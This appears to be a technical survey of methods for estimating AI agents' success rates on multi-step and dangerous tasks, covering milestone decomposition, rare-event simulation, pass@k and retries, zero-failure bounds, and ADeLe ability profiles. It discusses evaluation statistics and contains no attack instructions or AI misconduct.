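With the milestones enforced, one of the ten measured rates fell outside the 97.5 percent interval around its milestone estimate. When only the final answer counted, seven did, all of them above their intervals. Two of the seven were above by less than two percentage points, which could be chance, since 100 runs leave a standard error of four or five points. Chance can't explain the results on the freon and folder tasks, where the estimates were 35 and 40 points too low.

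The gap has a simple cause. The true success rate is

P(success) = P(success through every milestone in order) + P(success in any other way),

and the milestone method estimates only the first term. One agent solved a problem in marathons per hour when the milestone expected kilometres per hour. Others guessed an intermediate result, or worked it out but forgot to submit it. In the shop, the other way is the hosted platform. With the rates above, about 8.6 percent of runs fail at the payment step. If the agent always rescues these runs by switching to the platform and then keeps the shop open with probability 0.85, the whole rate rises from 0.65 to 0.73.

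The models in this test are long outdated, but the missing term doesn't depend on the model, and more capable agents probably find more alternative routes. Some tasks leave little room for alternatives. In one task used by Phuong and co-authors, the agent has to download software, create a Bitcoin wallet and generate an address, which seems possible only in that order. But for most dangerous tasks, an evaluator can't assume that the milestones cover every route, so a low product is weak evidence that the agent would rarely succeed.

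### When prepared states make the estimate too high

Only the script task missed its interval even with the milestones enforced. Just seven of 100 runs passed its first milestone, and the work in all seven was poor, so the agent had a bad starting point for the second. When the researchers restarted the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate went from too low (0.1 percent) to too high (4.3 percent), compared with a measured rate of 1 percent.

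*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 100 chains of related software bugs, with about three bugs per chain. In one condition, the agent started each bug from code in which human programmers had correctly fixed all the earlier ones. In another, it continued from its own earlier fixes. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the agent's history, the agent solved 58.9 percent of bugs when it started from the correct code and 36.5 percent when it continued from its own. In one chain, the agent fixed a bug but also rewrote three unrelated files. A later bug involved two of those files, and all eight tests for it failed.

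The difference is much smaller for whole chains. Agents solved every bug in 20.0 percent of chains when each bug started from correct code, and in 17.0 percent when they worked on their own code. The per-bug rate falls further, from 58.9 to 36.5 percent, because it includes bugs that agents reached after failing an earlier one. Failures on those bugs don't lower the whole-chain rate, because the chain has already failed, and the chain rule leaves them out because it uses only rates after success. The prepared states therefore somewhat overstated whole-task success here, but by much less than the drop in the per-bug rate.

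Multiplying overall success rates is risky. In the same data, a 36.5 percent success rate on each of three bugs would imply a success rate of about 5 percent for the whole chain, far below the measured 17 percent. Successes cluster in the same chains, partly because some chains are easier than others.

A prepared state can also give the agent information it would otherwise have to find. If one step is to find a bug and the next is to fix it, starting at the second step may reveal where the bug is. Separate tests may also allow more tokens or retries in total than one long run. On the SWE-Milestone benchmark, agents scored about 80 percent or more when they started each milestone from a clean snapshot, but the best score for continuous work on the same code was 38 percent. Peng and colleagues point out that this gap doesn't by itself measure the harm from the agent's own earlier work, because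 the separate scores have to be combined to predict the result for the whole sequence. For example, multiplying four success rates of 80 percent gives 41 percent.

Multiplying rates from separate tests can also underestimate the success rate of the whole task, even when there is only one route. Suppose the agent chooses a good plan in 90 percent of runs, and a good plan makes all four steps succeed while a bad one makes them all fail. If each test starts afresh, the agent chooses a new plan for each step, so each step succeeds 90 percent of the time and the product is about 66 percent. In a single run of the whole task, the agent chooses only once, so it succeeds 90 percent of the time.

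Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give two conditions under which the product is an upper bound on the success rate for one pass through the task. There must be no alternative routes, and the success rate from each prepared state must be at least as high as the agent's rate at that step after every possible history. Matching the agent's average rate isn't enough, as the example with the plan shows. Tests from prepared states don't check either condition, so evaluators need other evidence that both hold.

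### Expert best-of-N

If the agent never gets past some milestone, its estimated success rate there is zero, and so is the product. For these cases, Phuong and co-authors proposed expert best-of-N. Each time the agent is about to act, the evaluators generate N options from the model and sort them from most to least probable. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first option that seems to make progress. The further down the expert has to go, the more help the agent has needed.

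Phuong and co-authors measured this help in bits. Picking the option in position i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, which amounts to multiplying the estimate by

1 / (i(i + 1)).

The factor is 1/2 for the first option, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over an infinite list, the factors sum to 1, because the factor for option i equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and neighbouring terms cancel. They can therefore be used as a probability distribution over positions, but they don't depend on how many of the options would have worked.

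Suppose a task takes ten steps and the first option is right at every step. The method estimates the agent's success rate as (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. An agent whose options were all right at every step would get the same estimate, even though it would always succeed on its own.

Højmark and colleagues explain the mistake by comparing the method with importance sampling, a standard technique for studying rare outcomes. It makes the outcome more common during sampling and then corrects for this by weighting each result by

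probability under the original process / probability under the altered process.

When nearly every option makes progress, the expert hardly changes what happens, so the weight should be close to 1, but expert best-of-N never gives a weight above 1/2. Rescaling the final estimates can't fix this, because an easy task with enough trivial steps gets the same estimate as a hard one. Each trivial step, such as printing a greeting, halves the easy task's estimate while barely changing its true success rate.

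This happened in their experiment, which used 16 options per action and three runs per task. The agent solved the doubling task in 96 percent of unaided runs, but the estimate was 0.4 percent. It solved the script task in 3 percent of unaided runs, and the estimate was 0.8 percent. Most of the estimates were far too low, even though the researchers left out runs that failed despite the expert's help, which could only have raised the estimates.

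The expert could instead count how many of the N options at each step make progress, and multiply the resulting fractions across the run. The same researchers tried this with ten options per action. The estimate for the doubling task rose to 0.98, close to the measured rate, but the estimate for the freon task was only 0.24, while the measured rate was 0.91. This method still leaves out runs in which the agent makes a bad choice and later recovers.

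### Repairs from rare-event simulation

Subset simulation is a standard engineering tool for estimating very small probabilities, such as the chance that a structure or a network fails. It defines a series of increasingly severe events that ends with the failure itself. The small probability is then a product of larger conditional ones (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026, *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*). This is the chain rule again, and Højmark and colleagues describe the milestone method as closely related. Subset simulation starts each stage from cases that reached the previous level and randomly changes them to produce new cases at that level, whereas the milestone method uses human-written starting points.

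A related technique, splitting, suits processes that unfold over time. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a version for computer networks. The simulator saves a checkpoint whenever a run reaches the next level, starts new runs from the saved checkpoints, and multiplies the shares of runs that reach each level. Højmark and colleagues did much the same when they started milestones from the agent's own successful runs. The levels can also be set adaptively, as in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which picks each new threshold from the scores of the current samples.

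Kanjilal and Bect warn that when a failure can happen in several separate ways, the samples these methods draw may get trapped around one of them and miss the others. The script task had a similar weakness, because every new run would have descended from the same seven poor solutions.

Weighted ensembles, which Højmark and colleagues suggest trying, keep the less promising runs as well. Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs of a hard version of the shop task, each with a weight of 0.01. At a checkpoint, five runs have a server and 95 don't. The evaluator continues 50 runs from each group, copying some at random and dropping others. The 50 runs with a server share that group's total weight of 0.05, so each has a weight of 0.001. The 50 without one share 0.95 and get 0.019 each. If ten runs with a server succeed, and one without a server opens a shop on a hosted platform, the estimate is

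10 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.019 = 0.029.

The milestone method would have counted only the runs with a server, giving an estimate of 0.010. The weighted estimate is right on average however the evaluator groups the runs, but a poor grouping makes it noisy. Here, a single success accounts for two-thirds of the estimate.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applied this technique to text. In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the rare event was a toxic continuation, with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. The benefit depended heavily on the measure of progress towards the event. The best measure grouped unfinished stories by the model's internal activity at first and by a toxicity score later. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 2.2 times as many samples to match its precision. With the toxicity score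 alone, the weighted ensemble was less efficient than ordinary sampling. With random groups, it missed the event about 91 percent of the time.

Finding a good measure of progress may be harder for agents. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose tool calls delete important data. The deletion either happens or doesn't, so it provides no score for runs that only came close. The ideal score would be the probability of eventually reaching the deletion from the current point in the run, but at the start of the run, that is the probability the evaluator wants to know.

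Yang and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, then weight the results to estimate the original model's rate. For some events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. They tested it on text from two small models, not on agents using tools. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies subset simulation to language models, but its samples are prompt-response pairs, not stages of a long task.

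The closest use on agents appears to be in Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took failed runs of coding agents, restored the saved state after many of the steps, and restarted the agent repeatedly from each one to see how often it succeeded. This success rate directly measures the progress score that Yang and colleagues call ideal. They did this to locate where a run went wrong, not to estimate a rare success rate, and they chose tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts.

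Their results suggest that guessing at an agent's progress is a poor substitute for measuring it. They asked AI judges to read one agent's failed runs and mark the first mistake in each. At 64 of the 95 marked steps they tested, the agent's measured chance of success didn't drop. But measuring that chance took an average of 331 restarts per failed run. They could exactly reconstruct only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, because programs in the other 24 printed values that changed each time. These agents worked in containers without internet access. An evaluator could copy the shop's test server 50 times in the same way, but not its account with a real payment service.

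## From single attempts to many attempts

Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the chance that an agent completes a task in a single attempt. But an agent that fails can often try again, and evaluators usually allow for this when they judge what a model could do. NIST, the US standards agency, ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. NIST took that one success to indicate that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. AISI likewise reports that a version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before, based on 3 successes in 10 attempts.

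These conclusions are consistent with the requirement that a capability involves reliable success if the claim includes a number of attempts. An agent that connects the payment service in 1 percent of attempts can't reliably do it in one attempt. But with 500 independent attempts, it has a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so it can reliably connect the service *within 500 attempts*. "Could" usually allows retries, because whoever wants the result often needs only one success.

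If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a step that succeeds 7 percent of the time, 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.48, so pass@10 is about 52 percent.

Brooker (2026) objects in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that the formula can make almost anything look good. A 20-sided die lands on any given number 5 percent of the time, but its pass@100, the chance of getting that number at least once in 100 rolls, is 99.4 percent. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, accepts the measure only for simple tasks with a reliable check for success and no person waiting for the result. These conditions exclude a shop whose customers would have to sit through nine failed payments, but not an attacker whose software tries passwords overnight. A forum post, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, advises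 evaluators to allow many attempts when the threat model makes them relevant. If the first failure would lock the attacker out, the relevant figure is pass@1.

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. *Bank-World* (2026) gave two models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. A Gemini model fully passed 19 tasks at least once but passed none all eight times. An Opus model fully passed 17 at least once and 6 all eight times. A bank would probably prefer the Opus model, while an evaluator asking what a patient misuser could achieve would give more weight to the 19 tasks the Gemini model passed at least once.

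### Retrying a step and retrying the whole task

Suppose a weak agent succeeds at each of the shop's four steps 7 percent of the time, and the steps are independent. One straight run succeeds with probability 0.07⁴, or about 1 in 42,000. If the agent can try each step up to ten times, recognise when it has succeeded, and keep its progress, it completes each step with a probability of about 52 percent and the whole task with probability 0.516⁴, or about 7 percent. Without keeping any progress, the agent would need about 3,100 straight runs to have the same chance of completing the task.

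Different rules for retrying give very different results:

| Rule | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| One straight run | 1 in 42,000 |
| Ten straight runs | 1 in 4,200 |
| 40 attempts at steps, each failure sends the agent back to the beginning | 1 in 1,200 |
| Up to ten attempts at each step, progress kept | 7 percent |
| 40 attempts to divide freely among the steps, progress kept | 31 percent |

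The third row beats the second because most runs fail at the first step and use only one attempt, so 40 attempts are enough for over 30 runs. The last row beats the fourth because a limit of ten attempts per step wastes some of them. An agent that gets its server on the second attempt can't use the other eight on payments. If it can divide the attempts freely, it needs only four successes among the 40.

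A step success rate of 7 percent is compatible with a whole-task success rate anywhere from 1 in 42,000 to nearly 1 in 3, and an evaluator can't determine from the step tests alone where in that range the true rate falls.

### Recognising a success

An agent that keeps its progress has to know when it has made some. This is easy with the shop's server, which either responds or doesn't, but other tasks are harder to check. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), the model Qwen3.8-Max made three attempts at each task in a large suite of scientific programming work. It solved 838 tasks at least once, but 383 of those only once. Many of its programs ran but computed the wrong thing, and failed runs matched the correct behaviour on about 75 percent of the diagnostic checks on average. For the 383 tasks it solved only once, someone without the benchmark's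 hidden tests might not have been able to tell which of the three programs was right.

A small error rate in the check matters a lot over several steps. Suppose a check accepts every correct result, but also accepts 5 percent of wrong ones, and the agent moves on as soon as the check accepts something. Each attempt at a 7 percent step then passes the check with probability

0.07 + 0.93 × 0.05 = 0.1165,

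and only 60 percent of the results that pass are correct. Within ten attempts, the agent moves on with a correct result 43 percent of the time instead of 52. Over four steps, the chance of success falls from 7 percent to about 3. If the check accepts 20 percent of wrong results, it falls to about 0.5 percent.

Even a poor check can be better than none. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) proposes a strategy for dividing attempts among problems and shows that it keeps its advantage as long as the check's false-negative and false-positive rates add up to less than one. This means the check must be more likely to accept a correct result than a wrong one.

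### One average for many tasks

The formula for pass@k applies to one task with one success rate, so evaluators go wrong when they put a benchmark's average into it. Suppose an agent has a 14 percent chance per attempt of connecting each of half of all payment services, and can never connect the other half. Its average is 7 percent, which would imply a pass@10 of 52 percent and a pass@100 of almost 100 percent. The true figures are 39 percent and 50 percent, because retries don't help with the services it can't connect.

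Real benchmarks show the same gap. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of a coding agent on each of 500 software tasks. The agent solved an average of 34.4 percent of tasks in a single attempt. Putting that average into the formula gives an 88 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts, but the measured figure was 52.9 percent. The average also implies that the agent would succeed in all five attempts 0.5 percent of the time, but the measured figure was 15.5 percent. The successes were concentrated in the tasks that were easy for the agent. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports an even sharper division with a small model. Of 128 tasks, the model solved 83 in none of eight runs and 10 in all eight, so retries made a difference only on the other 35.

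Evaluators should therefore compute pass@k for each task and then average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain. If an agent succeeds in C of N runs of a task, the standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success:

1 − (number of ways to choose k of the N − C failures) / (number of ways to choose k of the N runs).

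If a model succeeds in 2 of 20 runs, the unbiased estimator gives a pass@10 of about 0.76. Substituting the observed success rate of 0.1 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^10 gives 0.65, but this method underestimates pass@10 on average.

The standard pass@k estimate needs at least k runs of each task, so it can't give a pass@1,000 from 20 runs. Extrapolating is hard because the result depends most on the problems the model rarely solves. For one problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the unsolved share of a whole benchmark falls more slowly because some problems have tiny success rates. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is still 1 percent after 99 attempts. A single problem with a success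 rate of 0.5 has less than a 0.1 percent chance of remaining unsolved after ten attempts.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fitted a curve to the spread of success rates across problems and used it to predict pass@k beyond the number of samples they had. Their predictions came much closer to the results of 10,000 samples per problem than those of the usual method, which extends a straight line on a logarithmic plot. They recommend spending most of the samples on the hardest problems. But they assume that every problem has a success rate above zero, so their curve predicts success on all of them with enough attempts and can't show that a task is impossible for the model.

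### When every attempt fails

Evaluators often see no successes on the most dangerous tasks. The standard estimate of pass@k is then zero for every k, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that the true success rate may still be above zero. In one condition of *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a small model had to multiply four-digit numbers written in base 7. It scored 0 percent with one attempt per problem and 26 percent with 32 attempts.

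A record of failures does limit how high the success rate can plausibly be. If the rate is p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had reported series of keyhole operations with no disastrous injury to a blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The paper gives the rule for more than 30 cases. For 20 cases the rule gives 15 percent where the exact limit is 14, and for ten it gives 30 percent where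 the exact limit is 26.

Even if a model fails a task n times in a row, the upper limit on its success rate still allows a high chance of success when it can retry. The limit is defined as the success rate at which n attempts would all fail 5 percent of the time, so at that rate another n attempts would include at least one success 95 percent of the time. Ten failures in a row are therefore compatible with a pass@10 of 95 percent.

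Multiplying such limits causes the opposite problem. Suppose an agent fails ten times at each of four steps. Multiplying the four limits of 26 percent gives 0.45 percent for one straight run. But if all four rates were 26 percent, 40 failures would happen only about 6 times in a million. Treating the 40 failures as one record gives a joint limit of about 7.2 percent per step when the four rates are equal. The limit for the straight run is then about 1 in 37,000, some 170 times lower than 0.45 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits may backfire in this way when used in further calculations. It recommends starting from a realistic prior estimate and carrying the full range of uncertainty through the calculation.

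### What a failure erases

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (October 2026), Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out what a record with no successes implies about a campaign of many attempts. They consider a task with k steps in a fixed order. The agent has B attempts in total, and each attempt is at one step and succeeds with probability p.

Under *full reset*, every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so it needs k successes in a row. That run could end at any attempt from the k-th to the B-th, which gives B − k + 1 possible positions, and the probability that a run ends at any given position is at most p^k. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most (B − k + 1) p^k.

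Under *full retention*, the agent keeps every step it has passed, so it needs k successes anywhere among the B attempts. For large B, there are about B^k/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed. This gives two approximations:

- full reset: P(completion) ≈ B p^k;
- full retention: P(completion) ≈ (Bp)^k / k!.

Both formulas hold in the limit as B tends to infinity and p tends to zero, provided that Bp^k also tends to zero under full reset, or Bp does under full retention. Outside these limits they can be badly wrong. For the weak shop agent with 40 attempts, Bp is 2.8, and the retention formula gives 2.6 for a probability whose true value is 0.31.

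Within the limits, the two rules give very different results. For four steps, each with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, and 100 attempts, the formulas give a probability of about 1 in 10 billion under full reset and 1 in 240,000 under full retention. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the probability under full reset but multiplies it by 16 under full retention. If progress is saved only after the second step, the probability is about 1 in 200 million.

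Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to results from Google DeepMind's 2024 milestone study. On a task that required implementing a research paper, two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent with this record could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence.

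If all four success rates are equal, the highest rate compatible with the record satisfies (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.088 and p⁴ ≈ 0.00006. No other compatible combination of rates has a larger product. Under full reset, (B − 3) × 0.00006 stays below 0.01 for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof over the entire range of compatible rates, without that approximation, raises the limit to 185. Under full retention, the limit from the same record is only 10 attempts.

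More testing helps far more in one case than in the other:

| Failures at each of four milestones | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

The full-reset figures come from the analytic bound. To show that a campaign of a million attempts at four milestones has a completion risk of at most 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed test runs under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. If an agent can save its progress, ruling out success over a long campaign by testing the steps separately may therefore take impractically many runs.

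### Learning and shared causes

As before, all these figures assume that the agent's success rate at a step never exceeds the rate measured from prepared states, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. The tests don't check this. With retries, the agent can learn from its own failures. For example, a payment service might reject the first request with a message that names the missing field, but an agent that starts each test afresh never gets to use that message.

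Suppose the agent succeeds 7 percent of the time on its first attempt at a step and 20 percent on each later one. Its chance of success within ten attempts is 1 − 0.93 × 0.8⁹, or about 88 percent. Its chance of completing four such steps is then about 59 percent, compared with 7 percent if every attempt had a 7 percent chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues' predictions don't cover this case either, since they assume fresh attempts and exclude agents that reflect on their mistakes or repair code using error messages.

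A shared cause can also decide many attempts, as when an agent's choice of plan settles all four of the shop's steps. In an extreme example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a hidden factor is favourable in a fraction r of campaigns. Every attempt succeeds in those campaigns and fails in the rest. Testing two steps in separate campaigns would suggest that they succeed together with probability r², but the true probability within one campaign is r. If r is 7 percent, the true probability is about 1 in 14, while the tests would suggest about 1 in 200.

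In the shop, the hidden factor might be whether the hosting company and the payment service both accept the owner's business papers. If they don't, retrying will never work. So a shared cause makes a straight run more likely to succeed than it would be if the steps were independent, but it makes retries within the campaign useless. With four steps and r at 7 percent, one straight run succeeds 7 percent of the time, and allowing ten attempts per step doesn't change that. Starting a new campaign helps if the factor can change, for example by using another business's papers.

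A possible shared cause also makes a record of failures weaker evidence. If the 40 failures came from separate campaigns and a single hidden factor decides everything in each campaign, the record shows only that r is at most about 8.8 percent. One straight run could then succeed up to about 8.8 percent of the time, whereas the calculation that assumes independence gives a limit of about 1 in 17,000.

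### What evaluators should record

For each step, evaluators should record what progress a failure erases, what resources another attempt uses, and whether anything limits the number of attempts. The shop's server keeps running when the payment step fails, but a payment service might lock the account after three failures. If every step had a limit of three attempts, the weak agent's chance of opening and running the shop would fall from 7 percent to about 0.15 percent. Evaluators should also record whether an "attempt" means one try at a step or a run of the whole task.

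Evaluators should record who or what checked whether each step had succeeded, and how often that check accepts wrong results and rejects correct ones. If the test used hidden answers to decide when to move the agent forward, the result applies only to users who have an equally good check.

Finally, evaluators should keep the result of every attempt, along with its position in the campaign and the account, saved state and task it used. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at one step in each of 100 campaigns and succeeds in 7 percent of them overall. If the attempts are independent, about 52 campaigns will contain a success. If one hidden factor decides whether all the attempts in a campaign succeed or fail, only about 7 will. If the success rate after several failures is lower than on first attempts, the failures probably share a cause, and if it is higher, the agent is probably learning from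 them. These two effects can cancel out, so a constant rate doesn't prove that the attempts are independent.

These comparisons require that some attempts succeed. When every attempt has failed, evaluators can make the comparisons on an easier version of the step, where the agent sometimes succeeds, but they then have to assume that the harder version behaves the same way.

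## Predicting untested tasks from a profile of abilities

The methods so far test each step of a task or each of its component capabilities. Evaluators can also predict success without testing any part of the task. They estimate a few of the model's underlying abilities from many other tests, rate how much of each ability the new task demands, and compare the model's abilities with those demands. For example, a shop agent may never have dealt with a customer who wants a refund after the deadline. If it usually passes other tests that demand as much social reasoning and everyday knowledge, an evaluator would expect it to handle the request.

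Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed this idea into a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025).

### How ADeLe works

ADeLe starts with 18 scales for what a question demands, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need for it, which can make it harder without demanding more of any ability. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can solve a level 3 question, and each further level divides that share by ten. This is meant to make a level 4 in chemistry comparable to a level 4 in logic.

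The language model GPT-4o then used a written description of each scale to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five of the paper's co-authors rated 50 questions per scale and settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

Next, the researchers ran 15 language models on all the questions and plotted each model's success rate against the demand level, one scale at a time. For level 3 in natural science, for example, they used only questions on which no other demand was above 3. They fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the points, and the model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should solve about half of the questions at level 4.3, more of the easier ones and fewer of the harder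 ones. Its average score on the questions used to fit that curve was 62 percent. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the average to below 40 percent but leave the ability at 4.3.

The 18 abilities make up the model's profile. In an example with four abilities, a model has the profile (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task has the demands (0, 4, 1, 0). Zhou and colleagues predict that the model will fail because its second ability is two levels below what the task requires.

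Their main predictor, however, is a random forest that doesn't use the profile. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of checks such as "is the logic demand above 3?". The researchers trained one forest for each model, using only the demand levels of the questions and whether that model had solved them.

### How well it predicts

The researchers measured accuracy mainly by AUROC. Pick one question that the model solved and one that it failed. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the solved question the higher chance of success, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

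| Predictor | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on all demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Random forest on averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Random forest on length, unusualness and guessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The demand levels help most on unfamiliar material, where an evaluator needs them most. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Training one forest took four seconds, while training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

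In the bottom row, three features that don't measure reasoning or knowledge account for about 70 percent of the forest's improvement over chance on familiar tasks. A correct prediction therefore doesn't show that the profile has identified why the model succeeded or failed.

Accuracy on new benchmarks also fell most for the reasoning models. It dropped from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so the shortage would be worse for current models.

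Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives an accuracy of about 88 percent for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The closest figures in the 2025 preprint are 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks, but those are AUROCs, not the share of predictions that are correct.

### Can strength in one ability make up for weakness in another?

An evaluator who wants to predict success from the profile itself needs a formula for combining the abilities. Let aᵢ be the model's ability on scale i and dᵢ the task's demand. The usual S-shaped curve turns the gap between them into a probability:

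σ(aᵢ − dᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aᵢ − dᵢ)).

This is 50 percent when the ability equals the demand, 88 percent when it is two levels higher and 12 percent when it is two levels lower. A *compensatory* model adds up the gaps first, so a surplus on one scale can cancel a shortfall on another:

P = σ[(a₁ − d₁) + (a₂ − d₂) + …].

In a *conjunctive* model, the task requires every demand to be met, so the probabilities multiply:

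P = σ(a₁ − d₁) × σ(a₂ − d₂) × …

Suppose the shop agent has an ability of 6 in programming and 2 in understanding people. Handling an angry customer's payment dispute demands level 2 in programming and level 4 in understanding people, so the gaps are +4 and −2. The compensatory model adds the gaps and gives a σ(2), or 88 percent, chance of success, because the agent's strength in programming offsets its weakness in understanding people. The conjunctive model gives 0.98 × 0.12, or about 12 percent, because it doesn't allow one ability to make up for another.

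To find out which model is right, evaluators could keep the social demand at 4 and vary the programming demand:

| Programming demand | Compensatory prediction | Conjunctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 50% | 10% |
| 6 | 12% | 6% |

As the programming gets easier, success keeps rising under the compensatory model but never exceeds 12 percent under the conjunctive model. Evaluators need several rows to tell the models apart because they could make the compensatory formula match any single row by changing the weights on the two gaps.

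Existing benchmarks seldom contain the right tasks for this. Covering every combination of six levels on 19 scales would take 6¹⁹ questions, or about 600 trillion. Demands also tend to rise together, so few questions are very hard in one way and easy in all others. This overlap affects the ability estimates too, because a level 3 chemistry question may also demand level 3 logic. If the conjunctive model is right, some of the failures that lower an AI model's estimated chemistry ability are failures of logic.

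Zhou and colleagues did compare formulas on their own data. They computed σ(aᵢ − dᵢ) for each of the 18 scales, added the chance of guessing the answer as a nineteenth value, and combined the values x₁ to x₁₉ with a generalised mean:

S = [(x₁^r + … + x₁₉^r) / 19]^(1/r).

With r = 1 this is an ordinary average, which lets high values make up for low ones. As r falls, the lowest values count for more. In the limit r = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks tasks in the same order as the conjunctive product. Of the three settings reported, the intermediate one, r = 0.25, had the highest AUROC at 0.757, compared with 0.741 for r = 1 and 0.738 for r = 0. These differences are small.

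The comparison also puts the conjunctive formula at a disadvantage, because the formula multiplies in the chance of guessing the answer. For an open question, that chance is close to zero, which makes the whole product close to zero even if the model can work out the answer. A fairer formula would treat guessing as an alternative to ability, like a second route on a capability map.

Another comparison gives weak evidence that demands interact. Logistic regression, a compensatory model that adds up weighted demands, reached an AUROC of 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks, while the random forest reached 0.84 and 0.75. The forest may have done better because it can learn that two demands together are worse than their sum suggests. But it can also learn that a single demand matters only above some level, and that alone could explain its lead.

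### Levels that may only give an order

Adding gaps makes sense only if one level is the same size everywhere on a scale. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that measures of AI capability don't meet this condition. They can usually show which of two models is better, but how much better depends on a curve the researchers chose. On the usual S-shaped curve, a rise in score from 27 to 50 percent counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50 to 88 percent counts as two. Other curves can fit benchmark scores equally well but give different numbers of units for the same rises.

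The objection matters more for some formulas than for others. Suppose the upper levels of the social scale are relabelled so that 2 stays 2 and 4 becomes 8. Every model and task keeps its place in the order. But the agent's gap on the customer's complaint grows from −2 to −6, the sum of the gaps falls from +2 to −2, and the compensatory prediction drops from 88 to 12 percent. A strict conjunctive rule, which predicts success only if every ability is at least as high as the demand, gives the same answer before and after. So does a random forest trained on the relabelled levels, because its trees split only on whether a demand is above some level.

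Zhou and colleagues treat the level numbers as true quantities, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3, although their written descriptions only put the levels in order. They justify this by linking the levels to the share of people who can solve a question. That link gives the levels a meaning for people, but it doesn't guarantee that a step from 3 to 4 makes as much difference to a language model as a step from 4 to 5.

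### Factors that describe a population

Researchers can extract the abilities from the scores of many models instead of choosing them in advance. They can use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying quantities, or factors, that explain why some models score higher than others. The ADeLe Team (2026) points out that such studies disagree on the number of factors: one found three, another found a single general factor, and a third found two. The studies covered different models and benchmarks.

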